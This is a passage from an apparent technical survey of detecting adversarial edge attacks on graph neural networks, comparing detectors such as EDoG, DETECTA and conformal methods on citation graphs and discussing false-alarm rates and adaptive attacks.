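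The next table gives the results for all the attacks, averaged over the degree groups. Rule is a private graph of 719 transaction rules at a company, with edges between rules that often trigger together. The Katz index is a simple baseline that counts the walks between two nodes and gives long walks less weight.

| Attack | EDoG, Cora | EDoG, Citeseer | EDoG, Rule | EDoG, mean | Katz index, mean |
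|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inserted edge | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Direct | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Indirect | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Mettack | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Xu, Yu and colleagues claim that EDoG achieves an AUC above 0.8 against the four attacks without knowledge of the attack type, but its mean AUC is below 0.8 for two of them. The results on Rule also raise the means considerably, and the Katz index did about as well as EDoG there. EDoG's clearest advantage is on direct attacks in the citation graphs, where the Katz index averaged an AUC of 0.54 on Cora and 0.38 on Citeseer.

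The paper also reports an AUC of 0.85 for direct attacks on Cora. That figure comes from choosing the best-suited component for each range of target degrees, which a defender who doesn't know the target cannot do. All the targets were nodes that the attack had caused the network to misclassify, and there were only 6 to 20 per graph for each targeted attack.

Even with the best of these results, an AUC of 0.91, someone looking for a single false edge in Cora would have to check about 470 true edges on average before reaching it.

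### Why deleted edges are harder to find

Neither the Jaccard screen nor EDoG can restore an edge that the attacker has deleted. To find a deleted edge in the largest component of Cora, a detector would have to search about 3.08 million unconnected pairs of papers, compared with about 5,000 edges to find an inserted one. If its AUC were 0.99 in both cases, it would rank about 31,000 normal pairs ahead of a deleted edge on average, but only about 50 true edges ahead of an inserted one.

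A missing edge is also less suspicious than an added one. Papers rarely cite work that shares no words with them, but most pairs of papers on the same topic don't cite each other, so a missing edge between two similar papers is only weak evidence of a deletion.

Xu, Yu and colleagues suggest analysing deletions in the inverse graph, which has an edge wherever the original has none, so that a deleted edge becomes an inserted one. However, the inverse of Cora has about 600 times as many edges as the original, and most of them are meaningless. The researchers did not test the idea. They concentrated on insertions because adding a citation is easier than removing one, and because insertions were more successful in their attacks.

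Altered edges are easier to find if a detector has already flagged the target. A paper with four links has 2,480 absent edges, which a link predictor could rank. Deletions can also be visible at the node itself, for example when an attacker removes all its links.

### Classifiers trained on structural measures

*DeepInsight* (2021) looks for such traces with a trained classifier. It classifies each node using six measures of the node's own position and eleven of the subgraph within two steps of it. These measures include the number of links, the share of nodes with only one neighbour, and several kinds of centrality. None of them uses words or class labels.

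One of the most useful measures is betweenness, which counts how many shortest paths run through a node:

B(i) = Σ over pairs s, t of n_st(i) / g_st.

Here g_st is the number of shortest paths between s and t, and n_st(i) is the number of those that pass through i. Suppose two groups of ten papers have no connection, and an attacker links a paper in one group to a paper in the other. All paths between the groups now run through these two papers. The betweenness of each rises by 90, because it now lies between the 9 other papers in its own group and the 10 papers in the other.

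The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It is trained on clean nodes and on nodes that a particular attack caused the network to misclassify. Using only the most informative measure, its accuracy was above 0.75 for Nettack and around 0.9 for Mettack. With the four best measures, it detected Nettack with an accuracy of 0.82 on Cora, 0.81 on Citeseer, 0.82 on Pubmed and 0.91 on Polblogs. Using all 17 measures raised accuracy by at most 0.01.

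GradArgmax, a gradient attack limited in the experiment to two edge deletions per target, was the easiest attack to detect. One measure was enough to detect it with an accuracy of 0.98. On the citation graphs, the attack often isolated a target by removing its only links. An attacked node can therefore be easy to detect even when the deleted edges are hard to identify. On Polblogs, where nodes have many more links, fewer than 10% of these attacks succeeded.

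*DeepInsight* compares its results on Polblogs with those of the 2019 neighbourhood test, which had AUCs of about 0.86 for Nettack and 0.70 for Mettack. The random forest reached 0.91 and 0.96, but it was trained on many examples of the attack it must find, which the neighbourhood test doesn't need. A defender could create examples by running known attacks on the graph, but the results might not hold for a different attack. Nettack raises a target's degree and betweenness, whereas GradArgmax lowers most of the measures that reveal it, so a forest trained on only one of these attacks could easily miss the other.

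The accuracies are also a poor guide to how many false alarms a defender would face. Accuracy and AUC are almost equal throughout the experiments, which suggests that about half the test nodes were attacked. If a detector correctly classified 82% of attacked nodes and 82% of normal nodes, and Cora contained 40 attacked nodes, it would flag about 33 of them and 440 normal nodes.

*Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) compares altered edges with unaltered ones on ten structural measures. An edge's betweenness is the share of shortest paths that run along it.

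| Attack | Edge betweenness, unaltered | Edge betweenness, altered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack, 4 changes per target | 0.0017 | 0.0083 | 4.9 |
| Mettack, 10% of edges | 0.0013 | 0.0037 | 2.8 |
| Random changes, 10% of edges | 0.0017 | 0.0036 | 2.1 |

The higher betweenness values agree with *DeepInsight*'s finding for nodes. However, random changes doubled the average too, so high betweenness partly reflects that an edge connects distant parts of a graph. A genuine citation between two fields can also have high betweenness. Wu, Cui and colleagues recommend structural measures for detecting attacks, but they report only averages here. A few extreme edges can raise an average while most altered edges have normal values, which may be why Zügner and Günnemann found no clear separation in the same property for Mettack.

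The two studies give conflicting evidence on whether attacks create tightly connected neighbourhoods. *DeepInsight* reports that Nettack raises the clustering coefficient, the share of a node's neighbours that are linked to each other. In the 2024 comparison, this coefficient was lower around Nettack's edges than around the others (0.0020 against 0.0039). The difference may depend on the graph. In *DeepInsight*, clustering was among the most informative measures for Nettack only on the dense Polblogs network, which the 2024 study did not use.

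### Repairing the label of a flagged node

Once a detector has flagged a node, the defender still needs a label for it. *Node Copying for Protection Against Graph Neural Network Topology Attacks* (2020) tests the node's features in other places in the graph:

1. Train a GCN on the attacked graph.
2. Use a graph autoencoder to compute a representation of every node, and find the ten nodes closest to the flagged one.
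3. Replace the features of one of these ten nodes with those of the flagged node, and let the trained GCN predict a label there.
4. Restore the original features, repeat this for the other nine nodes, and average the ten predictions.

The flagged paper keeps its own words but temporarily gets other papers' neighbours. Suppose an A paper is copied to four places with only A neighbours and to six places with three B neighbours each. If the paper is simply averaged with its neighbours, the prediction is (1, 0) in the first four places and (0.25, 0.75) in the other six. The average over all ten places is (0.55, 0.45), so the paper correctly gets label A, whereas a majority vote would choose B. In the experiments, averaging the predictions was usually slightly better than voting.

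The experiments used the targeted form of DICE to attack 50 nodes at a time, replacing about half of each node's links. The GCN was trained with ten labelled papers per class. The table compares its accuracy on the attacked nodes with that of a neural network that ignores the edges.

| Graph | GCN before copying | GCN after copying | Network without edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 51.2% | 56.2% | 48.9% |
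| Citeseer | 42.2% | 50.3% | 39.4% |
| Pubmed | 51.7% | 63.3% | 65.8% |

Copying recovered between 5 and 12 percentage points of accuracy. On Pubmed, ignoring the graph worked even better. With twenty labels per class, copying raised accuracy on Cora only from 58.2% to 59.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Kipf and Welling's GCN reached 81.5% on the clean graph with the same number of labels, so copying did not recover most of the lost accuracy.

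The autoencoder also learns from the attacked graph, so false edges can affect which ten nodes it selects. When the attack replaced three quarters of the links on Cora and the GCN had ten labels per class, averaging the selected nodes' own predictions gave the correct label for only 21.2% of targets. Copying the target's words to those nodes raised this to 39.3%, but the GCN was correct for 38.8% without any repair.

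The procedure assumes that the detector is perfect and that no attacked node is in the training set. The experiments used random false neighbours, so they don't show how well copying would work after Nettack.

A real detector would flag normal nodes too. *Node Copying* states that the procedure usually leaves their labels unchanged, but even rare mistakes could outweigh the benefit. The detector described earlier flags 36 of Cora's 40 targets and about 245 normal papers. Raising accuracy on those 36 targets by 5 percentage points would correct about two labels. If copying also made two of the normal papers' correct labels wrong, there would be no net gain in correct labels.

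## When detection fails: indirect, whole-graph and adapted attacks, and false alarms

The best detectors of attacked nodes reached AUCs of about 0.9, but only in tests where the attacker changed the target's own edges, took no account of the detector, and worked on a homophilous graph. AUCs drop sharply when the attacker changes edges elsewhere. There is much less evidence about what happens when the other two conditions don't hold. Even with an AUC of 0.9, a detector can raise many more false alarms than there are attacked nodes.

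### Indirect attacks

In an indirect attack, the false edges lie at least one step away from the target. In the two-class example, suppose the features are averaged twice, as in a two-layer GCN. The target and its two neighbours belong to class A, and each neighbour has one other link, to another A node. If the attacker links one of the neighbours to three B nodes that each have three B neighbours, the target's margin falls from 1 to 0.67. Linking the target itself to the same three nodes would instead reduce the margin to 0.03.

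The target still has the same two neighbours with the same words, so comparing its words with theirs gives the same result as before the attack. The network also still labels both neighbours A, although the probability of A for the altered one drops from 1 to 0.52. The clearest conflict is around the altered neighbour, which now has two A neighbours and three B neighbours. A disagreement test may well rank that node above the target, which counts as an error under the scoring rule for targeted attacks.

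Xu and colleagues tested eight detectors on the indirect version of Nettack. The last column gives each detector's mean AUC for direct Nettack attacks on the same four graphs.

| Detector | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Pubmed | Mean, indirect | Mean, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amen | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Radar | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Autoencoder | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
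| Word overlap (Jaccard) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| KL (2019) | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| JS (2021) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| DETECTA, features | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| DETECTA, similarity | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

No detector had an AUC above 0.72 on any graph. The similarity version of DETECTA did best on three graphs and the JS test did best on Pubmed. With 40 targets, the standard error is about 0.05, so their order is uncertain. An AUC of 0.66 on Cora means about 830 normal papers rank above a target on average.

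The feature version of DETECTA lost the most. It beat the JS test on every graph for direct attacks but did worse on three of the four for indirect attacks. This may be because its random walks start at each neighbour and favour nodes that support the neighbour's predicted label. In the example, the altered neighbour still has the label A, so its walks lead mainly to A nodes and make it look like an ordinary A node. The JS test compares predictions that the network has already averaged, which still contain a trace of the B nodes. This averaging makes direct attacks harder to detect but would help a little in detecting indirect ones.

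The similarity version's lead is hard to interpret because that version's score depends mainly on a node's number of neighbours, which an indirect attack doesn't change for the target. Some of the AUC may reflect the fact that many targets have many neighbours, rather than any effect of the attack, and the same nodes might have ranked highly before the attack.

Indirect attacks are also hard to detect partly because many of them have little effect. In the first experiments with Nettack, about two thirds of the indirectly attacked targets in the citation networks kept their correct label. Missing a target that the attack barely affected does no harm, so it would be more useful to score detectors only on targets whose label changed.

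EDoG, which ranks edges, detected the false edges of indirect attacks better (mean AUC 0.83) than those of direct attacks (0.76). A defender using a node detector could also examine the neighbours of every flagged node. On Cora, where a paper has about four links, this would mean checking up to five times as many papers.

### Whole-graph attacks

Xu and colleagues let DICE and Mettack change 5% of the edges, or about 250 edges on Cora. If the changes were spread at random, about 450 papers would count as attacked, most with only one altered edge.

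| Attack and graph | Word overlap | KL (2019) | JS (2021) | DETECTA, features | DETECTA, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, Cora | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| DICE, Cora-ML | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| DICE, Citeseer | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| DICE, Pubmed | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Mettack, Cora | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Mettack, Cora-ML | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
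| Mettack, Citeseer | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Mettack, Pubmed | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The KL test averages 0.61 for each attack, below even the autoencoder's mean of about 0.66. Word overlap is no better than guessing for Mettack on Cora and Citeseer.

Deletions make up about half of DICE's changes and explain some of its low scores. If a node with four A neighbours loses one, the other three still agree, so a disagreement test can't detect the change. If half of the attacked nodes have only lost an edge and rank like normal nodes, and the test ranks the other half perfectly, the AUC is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Both versions of DETECTA score close to this on three graphs. Their higher scores on Pubmed may be related to degree, because an edge picked at random is more likely to belong to a node with many links, and such nodes tend to have more varied neighbours.

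Mettack mostly inserts edges, and the feature version of DETECTA detects it much better than it detects DICE on three graphs. Xu and colleagues suggest that whole-graph attacks tend to target nodes with few links, where this version works best. When a node with two links gains one false neighbour, that neighbour makes up a third of its neighbourhood.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues obtained better results for Mettack with their KL scores than the 2022 comparison did with the KL test, which had an AUC of 0.55 on Cora and 0.59 on Citeseer. Their prox2 score, which compares pairs of neighbours, had 0.72 and 0.73, and prox1, which compares a node with its neighbours, had 0.65 and 0.61. With several hundred attacked nodes, the standard error is about 0.02, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap on Cora.

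Xu and colleagues describe their version of the test only as the KL divergence of predictions in the local neighbourhood. If they used prox1, the gap shrinks to 0.10 on Cora and 0.02 on Citeseer. The budgets may also differ, but Zhang and colleagues don't state how many edges Mettack changed. A larger budget would give more nodes two or three false neighbours, making them easier to detect than nodes with one.

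### Attacks with local and homophily constraints

Zhang and colleagues suspected that Nettack can be detected because its changes are hidden only in global statistics. They pointed out that researchers measure the attack's damage at one node but measure how noticeable it is across all nodes.

*On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* examines how little these global statistics restrict an attacker. It covers four tests that compare a graph before and after an attack. One is the likelihood-ratio test on degrees that Nettack uses. The other three apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the nodes' degrees, their clustering coefficients, and the similarity between each node's features and its neighbours' features. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is

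D = max over x of | F(x) − F′(x) |,

where F(x) is the share of nodes with a value of at most x before the attack and F′(x) is the share afterwards.

Changing one node's value can move D by at most 1/n in a graph of n nodes. For a graph of Cora's size, a test at the 5% level requires D to exceed about 0.039, so an attack that changes fewer than about 96 nodes' values cannot trigger the test, however extreme the changes are. Five false edges attached to one paper change the degrees of only six nodes.

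The experiments used PGD as a whole-graph attack on Cora, with budgets from 4% to 20% of the edges. An adapted version started with a larger pool of harmful edges and selected those that changed the chosen statistic least. This reduced the four noticeability scores by 64% to 100%, and three of them by at least 97%. The attack's effect on accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, and for two of the tests it increased slightly. All four scores stayed near zero until the attacker had changed between 5% and 12% of the edges, and none was statistically significant below 10%.

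These results show that an attacker gives up very little by satisfying a global constraint, even one on homophily. But the tests require the original graph, so attackers use them to check their own work, and a defender who has only the poisoned graph could not run them. The results therefore don't show that an attacker could evade prox2 or DETECTA as easily.

A local constraint limits the number of edge changes at each node. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses such constraints for attacks on many nodes at once. It cites an analysis of synthetic graphs in which attacks were usually noticeable if they changed more edges at a node than the node originally had. Nettack's original budget, the target's degree plus two, exceeds this limit by two. In the one-step averaging example, a target with two neighbours would keep a margin of 0.2 if the attacker could insert only two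 edges. But real targets are often more fragile. In the 2026 benchmark, changing a single edge misled the GCN on nearly a third of the Cora targets.

Two attacks from 2022 limit how much homophily the graph loses. *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure* (2022) measures homophily as the share of edges that join nodes of the same class, and adds a term to the attack's objective that restricts how far this share can fall. The share is a global statistic and changes slowly. If 80% of a graph's edges join nodes of the same class and an attacker adds 5% more edges, all between classes, the share falls only to about 76%.

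*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) uses each node's similarity to its neighbours instead, to judge how natural the links between an attacker's added nodes and their targets would look. A fixed limit, checked after each change as Nettack checks degrees, does not work well here, so the method adds a penalty to the attack's objective.

Theory suggests that an attacker can't entirely avoid making the target's surroundings less homophilous. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) analyses the effect of a single structural change on a target in a homophilous graph. The attack gains only from adding connections to other classes or removing connections to the target's own class.

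This statement is about classes, but the similarity test above uses features. An attacker may be able to evade a word-based test such as Jaccard similarity by linking the target to a node from another class that has similar words. Tests that compare predicted classes seem harder to evade, because a false neighbour is only useful if it pushes the target towards another class. Avoiding these tests might therefore make an attack less successful, but the studies discussed here don't measure by how much.

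### Defences and detectors against an informed attacker

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) categorised 49 published defences and tested seven popular ones of different types, including the Jaccard screen, GNNGuard and GRAND. They designed attacks specifically for each defence, assuming the attacker had perfect knowledge of the model and the data. For comparison, they also tested the defences as most studies do, by transferring attacks designed for an undefended GCN.

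Robustness here is the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget. For attacks on single nodes, each split of Cora-ML and Citeseer had 120 targets, each with 1 to 25 links. The adapted attacks reduced robustness by 40% on average, and the reduction was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Against whole-graph attacks, almost half the defences did worse than the undefended GCN. GRAND and a defence that replaces the average over neighbours with a kind of median kept some of their advantage in certain settings.

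Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour to develop a first working attack on the Jaccard screen. They explain that many defences filter edges by a property that separates false edges from true ones, often identified from the output of a single attack such as Nettack. An attacker who knows the filter can limit the search to edges that pass it. The same argument applies to detectors that use a fixed property.

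The attacks adapted to GNNGuard and GRAND deleted edges much more than usual. Attacks on another defence worked best when they linked nodes to high-degree nodes. Nettack and similar attacks mostly insert edges and seem to choose low-degree nodes more often, so a detector trained on those patterns could miss an attack adapted to a defence, even if the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

Ngo and colleagues tried an adaptive version of PR-BCD, but it made little difference. Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted their attacks more thoroughly by redesigning the attack around each defence's mechanism, trying several methods and keeping the strongest result at each budget.

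Xu, Yu and colleagues also tested the edge detector EDoG against an attacker who had full knowledge of it and tried to bypass it. They report that the attacker's success rate remained very low. They argue that the generation model assigns a low probability to false edges when there are only a few, and the outlier test detects them when there are many.

This claim is hard to reconcile with EDoG's AUC of 0.68 for direct attacks on Cora. Even when the attacker ignored the detector, a false edge looked less suspicious, on average, than about a third of the true edges. EDoG's developers also designed the adaptive attack on it, and a weak adaptive attack can make a detector look stronger than it is.

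The other edge detector is LEO, a graph network that learns to score edges. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* introduced LEO, which separated false edges from true ones better than eleven alternatives in 23 of 28 cases. The study also used LEO's scores to build a measure of noticeability. Adapted attacks reduced this measure less than they reduced existing ones.

The studies discussed here include no comparable test of node detectors. The experiments on prox1, prox2, GraphSAC and DETECTA, and the comparison that included the JS test, all used attacks designed to fool the classifier, not the detector. Work on images gives reason for caution. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner easily circumvented ten detectors of manipulated images in 2017. As a first check, a developer could run a node detector on the attacked graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues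 published, although those attacks are adapted to defences, not detectors.

### Attacks on anomaly detectors

Attackers have also targeted general anomaly detectors. *BinarizedAttack* concerns OddBall, which counts the nodes N and the links E in each node's immediate neighbourhood. In many graphs, ln E rises roughly in a straight line with ln N. OddBall fits this line to all the nodes, uses it to predict a number of links Ê for each, and computes

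score = ( max(E, Ê) / min(E, Ê) ) × ln( |E − Ê| + 1 ).

Suppose OddBall's fitted line predicts about 18 links for a neighbourhood of 11 nodes. If all 11 nodes are linked to each other, the neighbourhood has 55 links and its score is 11.3. With 25 links, the score would be only 3.0. An attacker can therefore lower the score by bringing the number of links closer to the prediction. The attacker is assumed to have full knowledge of the graph and the detector, and alters edges before OddBall fits the line, so every altered edge can also move the line.

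*From Bi-Level to One-Level* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2022) reports the results and extends the attack to GCN-based detectors. In each of six graphs, they drew ten targets from the 50 nodes with the highest OddBall scores. Changing less than 2% of the edges lowered the targets' average score by up to about 90%.

The six GCN-based detectors learn from labelled anomalies, which in this experiment were 150 nodes per graph that the researchers had formed into cliques. The attacker optimised the changes against a simpler surrogate and didn't know which detector the defender used. The table gives the detectors' mean AUCs.

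| Share of edges changed | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 2–5% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 7–10% | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 10–15% | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 20–25% | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Attacks with small budgets did limited damage, and the detectors' performance fell close to chance only after the attacker had changed a fifth or more of the edges. Zhu, Lai and colleagues tested whether the attacks changed node degrees, and found a significant shift on Citeseer but not on Cora. Their test compares only the average degree, so an attack that inserted and deleted equal numbers of edges would always pass.

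Training on attacked graphs can reduce this weakness. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) studies a detector that classifies traffic flows in a computer network, where machines are nodes and flows are edges. An attacker can add flows from machines they already control, or add new machines. Adding machines affected the detector only when the attacker added more than 100. Detectors trained on mild versions of these attacks consistently withstood stronger versions better than the original detectors did. The training and test attacks made the same kinds of change, so the benefit might not extend to other kinds.

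### Heterophilous graphs

A disagreement test relies on the neighbours of a normal node mostly agreeing. If the network confidently assigns all ten of a node's neighbours to the same class, their Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0, and one false neighbour from another class raises it to 0.30. If the ten neighbours are spread evenly over five classes, the divergence is already 1.61 before the attack. Adding a false neighbour from any of those five classes lowers it to 1.59, so the attacked node looks slightly more normal.

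*How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* finds that an effective attack on a heterophilous graph can raise or lower homophily, depending on the degrees of the target and of the node at the other end of the altered edge. A defender therefore would not know whether to look for unusual disagreement or agreement.

The AUCs for prox1, prox2, GraphSAC and DETECTA all come from citation networks and Polblogs, where linked nodes tend to belong to the same class. The studies reporting them do not include Squirrel or Chameleon, the 2026 benchmark's heterophilous graphs, where a single edge change could mislead a GCN on most targets.

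A detector could instead learn which mixture of neighbours is normal for each class. In a heterophilous graph, nodes of class A might usually link to B and C but rarely to D, so a D neighbour would be suspicious. EDoG's outlier test comes close to this, because it describes the classes around both ends of an edge without requiring them to match. But EDoG was tested on two citation networks, a company's transaction rules and synthetic graphs. The learned mixture would also be of little use if normal nodes of the same class had very different neighbours.

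### How many flags are false

On Cora, the 2019 test detected 79.5% of Nettack's targets, with a false-positive rate below 15%. With 40 targets and a rate of exactly 15%, the test would flag about 32 targets and 367 normal papers, so only 8% of the papers it flagged would be targets. The number of false flags may be somewhat lower, since 15% is an upper limit.

In general, if a share π of the nodes is attacked, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

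precision = rπ / ( rπ + f(1 − π) ).

| Attacked papers | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 373 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 373 | 0.2% |
| 40 | 32 | 367 | 8% |

The number of false flags hardly depends on whether an attack has occurred. A defender who sees about 400 flags can't tell from the count whether 40 papers were attacked or none. At the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to be 1.3% with 40 targets, or 0.03% with one, for half of the flags to be correct. On a graph the size of OGB-arXiv, a false-positive rate of 15% would produce about 25,000 false flags.

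Whole-graph attacks are harder to detect node by node, but the list of flagged nodes can be more reliable because more nodes have been attacked. If 450 papers in Cora were attacked and a detector found half of them at a false-positive rate of 15%, it would flag 225 attacked papers and about 305 normal ones, so about 42% of the flagged papers would be attacked ones.

*β-GNN* (2025) warns that cleaning a graph unnecessarily can distort it, so it helps to know first whether anyone has attacked the graph. The method learns a parameter, β, that balances the model's performance against its robustness and indicates how severely the graph has been perturbed. β might reveal a large attack, but it is a single number for the whole graph, so it probably changes very little when someone adds five edges around one node, and it doesn't show which nodes to check.

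### Conformal control of false alarms

Conformal prediction controls the false-alarm rate without the normal curve that the 2019 test relies on. It compares a new case with examples known to be normal. Ennadir, Alkhatib and colleagues (2023), in *Conformalized Adversarial Attack Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, apply it to whole graphs, such as molecules, where the task is to decide whether a new graph has been attacked:

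1. Collect graphs that nobody has attacked, and set some of them aside for calibration.
2. Create attacked versions of the remaining graphs, and train a GCN to tell them from the originals.
3. Use this GCN to compute an attack score α for each of the q calibration graphs and for the new graph.
4. Compute the p-value below, and flag the new graph if p is less than ε, the false-alarm rate that the defender accepts.

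p = ( number of α_i > α_new + τ × number of α_i = α_new ) / (q + 1)

Here τ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If three of 99 calibration graphs have higher scores than the new graph, the p-value is 3/100, and the method flags the new graph if ε is 5%.

The guarantee comes from symmetry. If the new graph is normal and comes from the same source as the calibration graphs, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it lands in the top five 5% of the time. This holds however badly the GCN separates attacked graphs from normal ones. A poor GCN finds fewer attacks but doesn't cause more false alarms. (The formula as printed leaves out the new graph's tie with itself, which can raise the rate above ε by less than 1/(q + 1).)

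Ennadir and colleagues tested the method on four collections of molecules and proteins. The false alarm rate on normal graphs was between 2.7% and 6.3% with ε at 5%, and between 6.3% and 11.3% with ε at 10%. Rates slightly above ε are unsurprising in a finite test set. On three of the collections, the method correctly classified between 83% and 96% of graphs in test sets that were half attacked and half normal. The attacks were random Gaussian noise, and the GCN had trained on the same kind of noise, so these accuracies are weak evidence of how well the method would detect a carefully chosen attack such as Nettack.

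The abstract suggests the framework could easily be adapted to node classification, but the conclusion leaves this to future work because the examples may no longer be independent draws from one distribution. Papers in Cora are not independent, since linked papers affect each other's predictions and one false edge can raise the disagreement scores of several papers at once.

A defender with a single poisoned graph also lacks a calibration set known to be clean. Calibrating on all the graph's nodes would not worsen the false-positive rate much, but a threshold set at the top 5% of the graph's own scores flags about 124 papers whether or not the graph was attacked.

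Even with perfect calibration on clean nodes, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean about 122 false flags on Cora. If the detector found all 40 targets, a quarter of its flags would be right. To expect no more than one false flag, the defender would need a rate of about 0.04%. The method can set the rate only in steps of 1/(q + 1), where q is the number of calibration nodes, so a rate that low would require nearly 2,500 clean nodes, about as many as the whole graph contains.
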